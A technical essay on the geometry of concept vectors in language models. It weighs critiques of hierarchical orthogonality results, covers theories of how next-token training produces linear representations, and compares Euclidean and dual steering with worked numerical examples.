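### Bleggs and rubes

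The main argument in the longer critique uses a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have six coordinates. Whitening can make all the vectors perpendicular and equally long, whatever they were before, because there are as many coordinates as tokens. We can then invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs", d, e and f are "rubes", and the bleggs are divided into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c).

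If each word vector has length one, the blegg vector that fits the magnitude theorem is the average of the vectors for a, b and c. Its dot product with the lant vector is 1/3, and its squared length is also 1/3, so

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}^\top(\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0$$

The blegg vector is therefore perpendicular to the step from blegg to lant, as Theorem 8 requires of a parent and child. The blegg vector and the contrast between bleggs and rubes are both perpendicular to the contrast between lant and nant. These right angles require neither a trained model nor meaningful categories.

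Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors instead of the average. With the sum, the calculation above gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the parent and the step are not at right angles. Using the average corrects this mistake and leaves the argument intact.

Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 coordinates, so whitening cannot make all its word vectors perpendicular. It does, however, fix how perpendicular they are on average. Whitening makes the covariance matrix of the word vectors equal to the identity matrix. For a vocabulary of V words, this implies

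$$\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{y,\,y'} \big(g(y)^\top g(y')\big)^2 = d$$

The average squared length of a whitened word vector is also d. If the lengths don't vary much, the average squared cosine is then d/d² = 1/d, the value for random directions. In any model, trained or not, whitened vectors across the whole vocabulary are therefore about as close to perpendicular as random ones.

But an average over the whole vocabulary doesn't rule out small groups of similar words. Whitening makes the variance in every direction 1, so the average vector of a category with 1,000 of Gemma's tokens can have a length of at most 16. The average cosine between two of its words can then reach 16²/2048, or 0.125, compared with 0 for random words. Smaller categories have a higher limit, and a category with 100 words has none. Within these limits, whether animal words are in fact similar depends on training.

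### Replacing the parent with a random category

Park and colleagues used three controls for the right angle between a parent and the step to its child. All three are easier to judge with the scores from the nonsense example. If the child's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then

$$(\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}})^\top \ell_{\text{parent}} = \|\ell_{\text{parent}}\|^2\,(\bar s - 1)$$

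where s̄ is the average score of the child's words on the parent's vector. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal" exactly when the mammal words have an average score of 1 on the animal vector. The paper's actual estimates come from discriminant analysis, but Park and colleagues describe them as similar to plain averages and use averages for their own explanation of the shuffled results.

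For one control, they replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosines moved far away from zero, from which they concluded that the original right angles were "not merely a byproduct of the high-dimensional geometry". But the words of an unrelated child should have an average score of about 0 on a random parent, since the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the parent's vector from the child's then gives a difference that contains the whole parent vector with a minus sign. If the two vectors have equal length, the cosine is

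$$\frac{-\|\ell_{\text{parent}}\|^2}{\|\ell_{\text{parent}}\|\cdot\sqrt2\,\|\ell_{\text{parent}}\|} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx -0.71$$

Any two unrelated vectors of equal length would give this value. Lee and colleagues also say in their survey that the contrast with random parents mostly reflects the nonzero length of a random vector. The corresponding control for two successive steps down the hierarchy has the same problem, and three unrelated vectors of equal length would give a cosine of −0.5.

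The control refutes a crude version of the critique, that near-perpendicular vectors alone would produce the paper's right angles. Those angles also require the child's vector to contain the parent's vector at full length. It is still unclear whether the two vectors overlap because of meaning or because they come from overlapping lists.

### Shuffling the words

To separate these explanations, Park and colleagues shuffled Gemma's word vectors among the words and repeated the test. The "animal" list might then contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and the "mammal" list might contain the first three of these. The lists are still nested, but the vectors in them are no longer grouped by meaning.

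The right angles remained. Every mammal is on the animal list, so every mammal's vector contributed to the animal average and scores about 1 on it. The average score of the mammal words is therefore about 1, which gives the right angle. The argument is the same as for bleggs and rubes, except that these vectors are nearly, not exactly, perpendicular. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation in an appendix and accept that nesting alone can explain the result.

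Any nested lists of words would have produced the right angles measured on complete word lists, so these angles are not evidence that the model represents a hierarchy.

### Separate samples for parent and child

Park and colleagues base their reply to the critique on the third control, which combines shuffling with the separate 70% samples of the parent's and child's words described earlier, so some of the child's words are missing from the parent's sample. The cosines stayed near zero with the correct word vectors but became negative with shuffled ones. Park and colleagues note that a cosine of −0.2 is "highly nontrivial" in a space of this size, and conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

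One can calculate the cosine of −0.2 from the sampling alone, even though its magnitude is nine times the chance scale of 0.022. When the vectors are shuffled, a word scores about 1 on the parent's vector if it was in the parent's sample and about 0 if it wasn't. On average, 70% of the child's sampled words were also in the parent's sample, so s̄ is 0.7, and the step from parent to child contains −0.3 times the parent's vector.

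The cosine also depends on the length of the step. An average of half as many random vectors has twice the squared length, so if the child has half as many words as its parent, the squared length of the step is

$$\|\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}\|^2 = (2 - 2\cdot0.7 + 1)\,\|\ell_{\text{parent}}\|^2 = 1.6\,\|\ell_{\text{parent}}\|^2$$

and the cosine is −0.3/√1.6, or about −0.24. For a child with a fraction f of its parent's words, the formula is −0.3/√(1/f − 0.4). This gives −0.10 for a child with a tenth of the words and −0.36 for one with nine tenths.

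The held-out test showed that, with the correct vectors, animal words missing from the parent's sample still score close to 1. If they score 0.9 on average, the child's average score is 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.97, and the cosine shrinks to about −0.03, assuming the lengths are in the same ratio as before.

| Comparison | Average score of the child's words on the parent's vector | Cosine of parent and step | Size relative to 0.022 |
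|---|---|---|---|
| Random parent of equal length | 0 | −0.71 | 32 |
| Shuffled vectors, complete lists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | 0.7 | −0.24 | 11 |
| Held-out words score 0.9, separate 70% samples | 0.97 | −0.03 | 1.3 |

(These are calculated values for plain averages. The last two rows assume a child with half as many words as its parent, or a child vector √2 times as long.)

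The difference between the correct and shuffled vectors in this control therefore shows that animal words, unlike shuffled words, share a component large enough to appear in words not used in the estimate. This result does reflect meaning, but the held-out projections had already shown it more directly. The control provides little evidence about whether the step to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal" for any deeper reason.

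The same effect explains why the cosines between successive steps down the hierarchy also turned negative after shuffling. If each category has half as many words as the one above it, the calculation gives a cosine of about −0.27. The grandparent's sample drops out of the dot product, and only the mismatch between the parent's and the child's samples contributes.

The comparison would be sharper if the parent and child samples had no words in common. The average score would then be 0 for shuffled vectors and still around 0.9 for the correct ones in this example.

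### Deviations that cancel

There is another reason to expect cosines near zero. Suppose that a parent's words divide completely among its children, and that every concept vector is the plain average of its words. The parent's vector is then the average of its children's vectors, weighted by the number of words in each. If child i has N_i of the parent's N words,

$$\sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\,(\ell_i - \ell_{\text{parent}})^\top \ell_{\text{parent}} = 0$$

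If the step from a parent to one child has a positive cosine with the parent, steps to its siblings must therefore have negative cosines that offset it, and vice versa. In the earlier four-word example, the averages are (2, 0.67, 0) for the animals, (2, 2, 0) for the mammals and (2, −2, 0) for the single bird. The cosine between the animal average and the step to mammals is 0.32, and for the step to birds it is −0.32. Neither step is perpendicular to the parent, but a graph of the cosines from many such families would still be centred on zero.

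WordNet fits these assumptions only roughly, because the paper leaves out categories with fewer than 50 words and some categories have several parents. Even so, we should expect an average near zero by default, so only the spread of the individual cosines can count as evidence. Park and colleagues plot a value for each category and describe the values as close to zero, but don't report their spread.

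The theorem predicts that mammals and insects score equally on the animal vector, but mammals could have scored higher because they are more typical animals. If mammals averaged 1.3 and an equally large group of other animals averaged 0.7, the step from the animal vector to the mammal vector would point partly along the animal vector, and the step to the other group's vector would point partly against it. Near-zero values for nearly every category are therefore some evidence that the children of a parent category score about equally on the parent's vector.

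Arbitrary groups of animals would probably pass the same test, though. If individual animal words score around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for 50 chosen at random would usually be within 0.04 of 1, so the step to this meaningless group would also be nearly perpendicular to "animal". The right angle therefore depends on how similarly animal words score on the animal vector, and it can't be used to tell "mammal" from a list such as "dog", "trout" and "wasp". A useful control would be to divide each parent's words at random and compare the spread with that of the real children.

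The estimation method also reduces the spread. Discriminant analysis finds a direction in which the parent's words vary little, which makes their scores more similar. The parent's sample includes about 70% of the child's words, even when Park and colleagues draw the two samples separately.

The chance scale of 0.022 may be too strict, because it assumes that the steps between categories could point anywhere in the 2,048 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues found that information about hierarchies in the intermediate layers of four other models occupies roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. If the differences between animal words in Gemma's last layer also occupied only that many dimensions, the chance scale would be between 0.06 and 0.08. Cosines of that size could then arise by chance, and would not be evidence for or against the theory.

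### Which results survive

The held-out projections are the paper's strongest evidence. Random, nonsensical and shuffled categories can all reproduce the pictures, because the pictures show words that were used to make the estimates. But these categories can't make new words score near 1, as the shuffled version of the held-out test showed.

High dimension can't explain the similarity between sibling categories either, because shuffling removes it. The average vectors of two unrelated lists have a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.022, however many words the lists contain. The averages of the critics' own joy and sadness lists have a cosine of 0.22, far outside this range. Shared words can also make averages similar, as they would for the critics' anger and disgust lists, which both include "displeasure" and "disdain". But shuffled lists keep their shared words, so overlap can't explain the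 similarity that shuffling removes.

The polytopes are much weaker evidence that the geometry comes from meaning. Each concept vector is a distinct corner of the polytope unless it lies inside the shape formed by the others, and Golechha and colleagues point out that this almost never happens by chance. Four points form a shape with at most three dimensions, which takes up none of the volume of a 2,048-dimensional space, so a fifth random point has practically no chance of landing in it. They cite a 1988 theorem showing that a new random point will almost always fall outside even a shape with far more corners than dimensions, unless the number of corners is astronomically large.

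In reply, the paper's author said that its contribution is giving concept vectors a length, and that polytopes follow naturally from this. He pointed to a more demanding prediction, which the published paper states as a corollary. When all word vectors are projected onto the space spanned by the differences between the concept vectors, all words for one value should land on a single point, and words outside the category should land at the origin. He acknowledged that the words scatter slightly in practice. Unlike the claim that the categories form a polytope, this prediction could fail, but the paper's plots don't test it properly because they include the words used for estimation. The prediction is also close to what the held-out projections check, extended to several categories at once.

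On complete word lists, the right angles follow from nesting, and on separate samples they follow mostly from the component that a category's words share. They are compatible with the theory, and their absence would have counted against it, but they add little to the evidence from held-out words.

Work since the critique supports a similar division. Nava and Wyart repeated the right-angle and held-out tests on Gemma 2B. They describe the hierarchical geometry as "real and robust" but argue that it need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. They used the same model and estimator as the original study, so their replication confirms the measurements but does not fix the problems with the right-angle test. They also predict that the leading directions of variation separate broad branches before narrow ones. This pattern is harder to attribute to high dimension, because random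 vectors would not separate branches in any particular order.

Sakata and colleagues ran a stricter held-out test in the intermediate layers. For places, they trained their linear maps on the branches for Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so both the categories and the names were new. They kept only names whose category the model could already identify in a multiple-choice question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps placed 68% of locations in the right category, compared with 41% for vectors made by averaging the names' vectors in each category.

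They also subtracted the vector for a name's category and added the vector for another, for example replacing France with Germany while the model processed "Paris is part of". The model then gave the new category a higher probability than the old one in 67% of tests for places and 57% for organisms. For vectors made by averaging, the figures were 42% and 18%. High-dimensional geometry alone can't explain these results, since nothing about a random vector would make Germany more probable than France. But the experiment doesn't test for right angles, and its vectors come from a different method and different layers.

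## Why training to predict words might produce concept vectors

The magnitude theorem shows what follows if a direction represents "animal" exactly, but it doesn't explain why such a direction would exist. Training optimizes only the model's next-word probabilities, so an explanation has to start from how those probabilities constrain the vectors.

For a single contrast, Marconato and colleagues give an exact answer. In the part of the space that affects the dot products, the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel if and only if some fixed, nonzero number β satisfies, for every text x,

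$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \beta\,\log\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid x)}{P(\text{man}\mid x)}$$

Real text can meet this condition only roughly. For example, a history of medieval wars makes "king" much more likely than "queen" without favouring "man" over "woman" to the same degree. The number β is the ratio of the two steps' lengths and can take any nonzero value, so the condition concerns only direction. It covers contrasts between words, not nested categories. **Identifiability** is the extent to which a model's probabilities determine the vectors behind them. Research on it can explain why parallel steps in one model recur in others with the same outputs, but Marconato and colleagues leave open why the first model has them.

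### A simplified world of hidden concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies why parallel steps arise in a simplified setting called the latent conditional model. This setting has a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female", and each combination of values has its own word. A text fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes "royal" but not "female", so the probability that the next word is "queen" is the probability that a royal person is female.

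Suppose first that "female" is independent of all the other concepts. Then, after any text that leaves the sex of the next word open, the odds of "queen" against "king" are the same as the odds of "woman" against "man". If the model has learned these odds, the step from "king" to "queen" and the step from "man" to "woman" have the same dot product with the vector of each such text, so the two steps are the same within the space that those text vectors span.

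This gives the steps equal lengths as well as a shared direction, but the theorem doesn't cover texts that settle the person's sex, which are the ones that matter for the concept. In the texts it does cover, the shared step has zero length if men and women are equally likely, because the log-odds are then zero. For a concept that depends directly on k others, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the steps lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions, so three such dependencies could require eight directions.

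### What gradient descent adds

After a text that settles the next word as female, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the logits of "king" and "queen" further apart. Jiang and colleagues study this push in isolation. Let Δ be the step from a male word to its female counterpart, and let λ_f and λ_m be the vectors of two texts that fix the sex and nothing else. With the text vectors held constant, gradient descent reduces

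$$e^{-\Delta^\top\lambda_f} + e^{\Delta^\top\lambda_m}$$

The difference between two word vectors acts as a linear classifier that separates two text vectors. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a classifier's loss turns it towards the direction with the widest margin, wherever it starts. The difference between "king" and "queen" separates the same two text vectors as the difference between "man" and "woman", so training turns both towards the same direction.

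When the text vectors are trained too, the word-side and text-side steps also align with each other. The simplest case has one word-side step u, one text-side step v and the loss L = exp(−uᵀv). An update with learning rate η adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v. This multiplies their sum by 1 + ηL and their difference by 1 − ηL, so u and v become more alike. If they start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and η is 0.5, the angle between them falls from 90° to 37° after one update and to 26° after two. Jiang and colleagues prove that the angle tends to zero and that both lengths grow without limit.

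Gradient descent therefore explains why a concept's steps share a direction, but not why they would have a definite length, because the length would depend on when training stops. Whitening would cancel any growth common to all word vectors, but the proof doesn't determine how fast one concept's steps grow relative to another's.

The alignment also suggests that training may favour a particular inner product. If every concept's text-side and word-side directions coincide, the ordinary Euclidean inner product is a causal inner product. This could explain why the Euclidean inner product worked so well for LLaMA-2, but it failed for Gemma-2B, which suggests that the alignment isn't reliable across models.

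Nested concepts don't fit the theory's assumptions. If "animal" and "mammal" are two of the yes-or-no concepts, the theory assigns a word to the combination "mammal but not animal", which is impossible.

### Simulations and a test on LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues trained small models on random worlds with three to seven concepts, using vectors with as many coordinates as concepts. The average cosine between steps for the same concept was at least 0.97 among word vectors, among text vectors, and between the two kinds. Linear representations still emerged with fewer coordinates, with a different optimiser, and when some combinations of concepts had no word. The last result allows for nested concepts, since nesting means that some combinations are missing.

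Steps for different concepts were nearly perpendicular even when the concepts depended on one another. In a trained model, a right angle between two concepts' steps is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are independent.

For LLaMA-2, the researchers took sentences from translated books in two languages and averaged the differences between their text vectors. They compared the result with the word-side directions of the 27 concepts from the 2023 experiments. Matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, though with lower cosines than in the simulations. This fits the theory, but the 2023 definitions already imply a positive dot product for matching concepts and zero for separable ones, without assuming anything about gradient descent. The theory goes further than the definitions by predicting cosines close to 1 for matching concepts, but the cosines in LLaMA-2 were not that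 high.

### How often a pair has to occur

In trained models, some relations are much more linear than others, and the frequency of words in the training data seems to explain much of the difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). For each relation, they fitted one linear map from the model's vector for the subject, taken from inside the network, to the last-layer vector that predicts the object. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They scored each relation by the share of these edits that worked.

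In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the relation's subjects and objects appeared together. The correlations with how often the subjects or the objects appeared at all were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. The average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Approximate average co-occurrences per pair |
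|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

For the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether a relation reached this count early or late in training. The counts are averages over a whole relation, so individual pairs can fall below them, and some relations became linear with less exposure.

A model can also give correct answers about a relation without representing it linearly. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked.

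These are correlations, and common relations may be simpler in other ways. A more direct test would be to train models on text with some pairs removed or repeated. The study also concerns maps between vectors in different layers, so it doesn't give a category such as "animal" a direction or a length, and it doesn't test nesting. Still, researchers could run a similar check on the WordNet experiments by testing whether held-out words score closer to 1 in categories whose words are common in the training data.

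### Text vectors as log-probabilities of concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that every combination of concepts has its own word. Their concepts can have more than two values and depend on one another in any way, and several combinations can produce the same text. They prove that under certain conditions

$$\lambda(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

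where the cᵢ are the possible combinations of concept values, A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. In other words, the text vector is roughly a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text.

The earlier example with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1) shows what this means. Let s be the log-odds that the next word is female and t the log-odds that it is French. In this model, the text vector is always

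$$\lambda(x) = s\,(0.5,\,-0.5) + t\,(0,\,1)$$

A text that makes a female word 90% likely and a French word 20% likely has s = 2.20 and t = −1.39, so its vector is about (1.10, −2.48). If another text lowers the probability of a female word to 10% and changes nothing else, the two vectors differ by a multiple of (0.5, −0.5), which is the same direction as the earlier steering vector, (2, −2).

With only two coordinates, this model must represent sex and language as independent for every text. A third coordinate could represent an interaction between them. For example, after some texts, the next word would probably be female if it were French but male if it were English. Two texts would then differ along a single concept's direction only if they had the same interaction.

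Distance along such a direction is meaningful here, because moving twice as far changes the log-odds by twice as much. But this distance varies with the text, unlike the length of a concept vector, and comparing distances along different directions still requires an inner product.

The theorem assumes that the model has learned the true next-word probabilities, that its word vectors satisfy the diversity condition described earlier, and that a text and its next word together almost determine the concepts. To keep the error small, Liu and colleagues also need a set of reference words that carry nearly the same information about the concepts. But A is built from the differences in that information, so the condition that shrinks the error tends to shrink the concept term too, unless the differences between word vectors also shrink. The condition isn't necessary, since the four-word model violates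 it and still satisfies the formula exactly. However, the proof is less reassuring for realistic cases than the phrase "mild conditions" suggests.

Concepts can be nested, but the log-odds of a parent concept aren't a linear function of the text vector. For example, if "stone" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "eagle" at (0, 1), the log-odds of an animal are log 2, or 0.69, for a text at (0, 0) and 2.02 for texts at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The first text lies halfway between the other two, so a linear probe that gives the correct log-odds for those two would also give 2.02 for the first. An exact "animal" vector can still shift the log-odds by the same amount for every text.

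Liu and colleagues tested their theory on the LLaMA, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 model families with the same 27 concepts. For each concept, they used the word pairs to compute a difference vector and train a linear classifier. After scaling to length one, each classifier's weight vector aligned with its own concept's difference vector and had a dot product near zero with the others. Random word pairs would probably give a similar result, because a classifier trained on a few points in a high-dimensional space tends to follow the difference between the averages of the two classes, and unrelated differences in such a space are nearly perpendicular.

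### Scoring sparse autoencoders against a probe

Liu and colleagues also use their theorem to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a dictionary of directions called **latents**. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, but they usually have no list of correct concepts to compare the latents with.

Liu and colleagues propose using supervised probes as the standard. For each of the 27 concepts, they train a linear classifier on the word pairs to estimate the probability that the concept is present. They then look for the latent whose exponentiated activation correlates best with this probability. They exponentiate because, according to the theorem, the text vector contains log-probabilities.

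They trained four kinds of SAE on the last layer of three Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their own version, which adds a component meant to capture dependencies between concepts, scored highest and rebuilt the vectors most accurately. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four.

A latent can represent a concept and still score below 1. Its exponentiated activation is proportional to the probability only if the activation rises by one for each unit of log-probability. If the activation rose twice as fast, its exponential would be proportional to the square of the probability, and the latent would score lower despite containing the same information. Picking the best match from a large dictionary, however, inflates the scores of concepts with few word pairs. The 27 concepts are contrasts between paired words, so the scores don't measure how well an SAE represents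 a category within a category.

### Broad distinctions first

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) presents a theory that covers both nested categories and the lengths of vectors. It starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the text in the training data and 0 if it doesn't. After each column's average is subtracted, a singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. If training continues indefinitely and the vectors are free to take any position, a word vector's coordinate for each pattern is approximately the word's weight in that pattern times the square root of the singular value, up to a rotation and an overall scale.

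Suppose the vocabulary is "dog", "eagle", "oak" and "tulip". Either animal can follow one text, either plant can follow another, and each word also has one text that only it can follow.

| | Animal or plant | Dog or eagle | Oak or tulip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| "dog" | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0 |
| "eagle" | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0 |
| "oak" | −0.66 | 0 | 0.71 |
| "tulip" | −0.66 | 0 | −0.71 |

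Both animals have the same first coordinate, as the magnitude theorem requires, and the step from "dog" to "eagle" is perpendicular to the contrast between animals and plants. In this example, the hierarchical geometry results from which words can come after which texts.

The broadest contrast has the largest singular value, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that a model learns such contrasts first. Their proof uses squared error rather than the usual cross-entropy loss. In that setting, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is tulip". It separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data and learned finer categories, such as organisms that live in water, between passes 40 and 200. Nava and Wyart found a similar order in the leading directions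 of Gemma's word vectors.

As in the work by Jiang and colleagues, the word vectors grow without limit, but here their proportions settle, so the data determines relative lengths as well as directions. Whitening then removes the influence of the singular values. In the example, it places the animals at 1 and the plants at −1 on the first axis, however strongly training separated the two groups. The gap of 2 equals the length that the earlier formula gives for a category containing half the vocabulary.

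Word frequencies also contribute to the lengths. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed training with fixed text vectors. For two words that both follow a given text in the data, gradient descent makes the difference between their logits equal to their log-odds, provided the model can fit them. If "dog" follows a text three times as often as "eagle", their logits differ by log 3, or 1.10. These differences stay finite, while the gap to words that never follow the text keeps growing.

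Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are words. Gemma-2B's vectors have far fewer coordinates than its vocabulary has tokens, so the theory doesn't apply to it directly. In samples from children's stories and Wikipedia, unlike in the example, the individual patterns had no clear meaning. Recognisable groups such as past-tense verbs appeared only when the researchers combined the signs of five to seven patterns. A category defined in this way is a region of the space in which some members are more typical than others, whereas the magnitude theorem requires a single direction on which all members score the same.

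## What adding a concept vector does to the output

The definitions and experiments so far have mostly measured steering by changes in log-odds between chosen pairs of words. But a word's probability also depends on the logits of all the other words. Steering can raise the odds of "queen" over "king" as intended while moving most of the probability to a third word. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues raise this objection to their own earlier tests, including the 2025 comparison of plant and animal words, and study how steering changes the whole distribution.

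### Distances between predictions

Their measure of distance between two text vectors is the KL divergence between the predictions:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero if P and Q are the same, and large if Q gives very little probability to words that are likely under P. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

For softmax distributions the divergence has a simple form. Let F(λ) be the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and let φ(λ) be the average of the word vectors, each weighted by its current probability:

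$$F(\lambda) = \log\sum_y \exp(\lambda^\top\gamma(y)) \qquad\qquad \varphi(\lambda) = \sum_y P(y\mid\lambda)\,\gamma(y)$$

The gradient of F is φ, and

$$D(P_\lambda \,\|\, P_{\lambda'}) = F(\lambda') - F(\lambda) - \varphi(\lambda)^\top(\lambda' - \lambda)$$

The divergence is therefore the gap between F and its tangent at λ. F curves more in some places than in others, so steps of equal length can have very different effects, which no fixed inner product on text vectors can reproduce. In a two-word vocabulary, raising the difference between the logits from 0 to 1 raises the first word's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a divergence of 0.120. Raising the difference from 5 to 6 raises the probability from 0.993 to 0.998, a divergence of 0.0025.

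The vector φ(λ) is the text's **dual coordinate**. It lies within the shape whose corners are the word vectors. If the differences between word vectors span the space, λ and φ determine each other, so they are two descriptions of the same prediction.

### Two midpoints between two texts

A straight line in λ is generally a curve in φ, so a straight line in λ combines two predictions differently from a straight line in φ. Halfway along the line in λ, each logit is the average of its two end values, so the probabilities are the geometric means of the end probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Halfway along the line in φ, the average word vector equals that of an even mixture of the two predictions. Suppose one text makes "Paris" likely, another makes "Berlin" likely, and both leave some probability for "the".

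| | First text | Second text | Midpoint in λ | Midpoint in φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| "Berlin" | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The midpoint in λ favours what both texts allow, like a logical "and", while the midpoint in φ keeps what either allows, like an "or". Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Near the midpoint in λ between two such texts, a language model gave more probability to shared continuations such as "the" and "called", and less to the two cities. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images and uses image vectors in place of word vectors. An image of a black-and-white dog was much more probable halfway in λ between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

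The midpoint in φ is an exact mixture only if the model can produce that mixture. A model with a few thousand coordinates and 262,000 words often can't. It then gives the prediction that minimizes the divergence from the mixture to the prediction.

### Adding a probe to a text vector

A common way to steer is to train a probe and add its weights to the text vector. Park and colleagues assume a probe β_W that gives the probability of a binary contrast W for every text vector:

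$$P(W=1\mid\lambda) = \sigma(\beta_W^\top\lambda + b_W)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and b_W is a constant. The probe acts on text vectors through a dot product, so it is the same kind of vector as a word vector. Text vectors and word vectors change in opposite ways under a change of coordinates, so adding the probe to the text vector λ gives different predictions in models that are otherwise equivalent.

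The dual coordinate is an average of word vectors, so it changes in the same way as the probe. Park and colleagues therefore add the probe there:

$$\varphi(\lambda_t) = \varphi(\lambda_0) + t\,\beta_W$$

This method is called **dual steering**, and the usual method is called Euclidean steering. Dual steering gives the same prediction in every equivalent model without requiring a choice of inner product.

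Researchers often seem to confuse the two kinds of vector. Yao and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Bhalla and others that adds both probe weights and steering vectors to a model's internal vectors, and compares the two by their cosine. The cosine requires only a choice of inner product, but using the probe's weights as a displacement also requires a scale.

### Father, mother and friend

After "He is my", a model might predict "father", "mother" or "friend". Steering from male to female should ideally move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". Park and colleagues use this example to show how Euclidean steering can go wrong.

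Suppose "father" is at (0, 0), "mother" is at (2, 0), "friend" is at (1, 1), and the text vector is (−2, 1). The vector for "mother" minus the vector for "father", (2, 0), is a perfect probe because its dot product with the text vector is the log-odds of "mother" over "father". We steer until "mother" has 50%, and then 90%, of the combined probability of "mother" and "father".

| | Start | Euclidean, 50% | Euclidean, 90% | Dual, 50% | Dual, 90% |
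|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "father" | 0.721 | 0.212 | 0.055 | 0.367 | 0.073 |
| "mother" | 0.013 | 0.212 | 0.496 | 0.367 | 0.661 |
| "friend" | 0.265 | 0.576 | 0.449 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Text vector λ | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.10, 1) | (0, −0.33) | (1.10, 0.19) |
| Dual coordinate φ | (0.29, 0.27) | (1.00, 0.58) | (1.44, 0.45) | (1.00, 0.27) | (1.59, 0.27) |

Adding the probe to the text vector raises the logit of "mother" by 4 and that of "friend" by 2. "Mother" starts with a much lower probability, so "friend" is the most likely word for a while, and it still has 45% of the probability when "mother" is nine times as likely as "father". Dual steering changes only the first coordinate of φ. The second coordinate equals the probability of "friend", the only word with a nonzero value there, so this probability stays the same. The text vector has to follow a curve to keep it constant.

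### The theorem and its assumptions

The first of the two parts of Theorem 3.1 in the 2026 paper concerns all the text vectors with a given probe score c. If one of them gives the prediction closest to the original, measured by D(P_{λ₀} ‖ P_λ), dual steering leads to it. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the closest point, the gradient has no component along the surface where the score is c, so φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) must be parallel to β_W.

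The second part says that this prediction also changes the off-target distribution as little as possible. This distribution treats "father" and "mother" as one item, a parent, and "friend" as another. The proof needs the probe to be correct for every text vector, and it needs the predictions to be **concept-factorizable**. This means that the model's prediction is equivalent to choosing an item first and then, if the item is a pair, choosing male or female with odds that are the same for every pair. The divergence then splits:

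$$D(P_{\lambda_0}\|P_\lambda) = m_0\,D(P^W_{\lambda_0}\|P^W_\lambda) + D(P^Z_{\lambda_0}\|P^Z_\lambda)$$

P^W is the distribution over male and female, P^Z is the off-target distribution, and m₀ is the total probability of the paired words before steering. Fixing the probe score fixes the first term, so minimizing the sum also minimizes the second term.

If the order of the two distributions is reversed, the first term is multiplied by the probability of the paired words *after* steering. Moving probability from the pairs to words like "friend" can then reduce the total. Park and colleagues use this to explain why Euclidean steering moves probability to words outside the pairs.

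Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *FishBack* that a prediction is concept-factorizable exactly when every word pair has the same log-odds. The log-odds match for all texts if the pairs share one difference vector, but the 2023 definition of a concept direction only requires the differences to be parallel. If the difference from "father" to "mother" is half as long as the difference from "king" to "queen", a text that makes "mother" three times as likely as "father" makes "queen" nine times as likely as "king". The condition also fails on real text, such as the history of medieval wars, which favours "king" over "queen" but not "man" over "woman".

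Park and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may fail, and argue that the two methods would still behave differently if it did. That seems right, but the guarantee about off-target words would no longer apply. Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the off-target change is as small as possible, and it needn't be zero in a model with far more words than coordinates.

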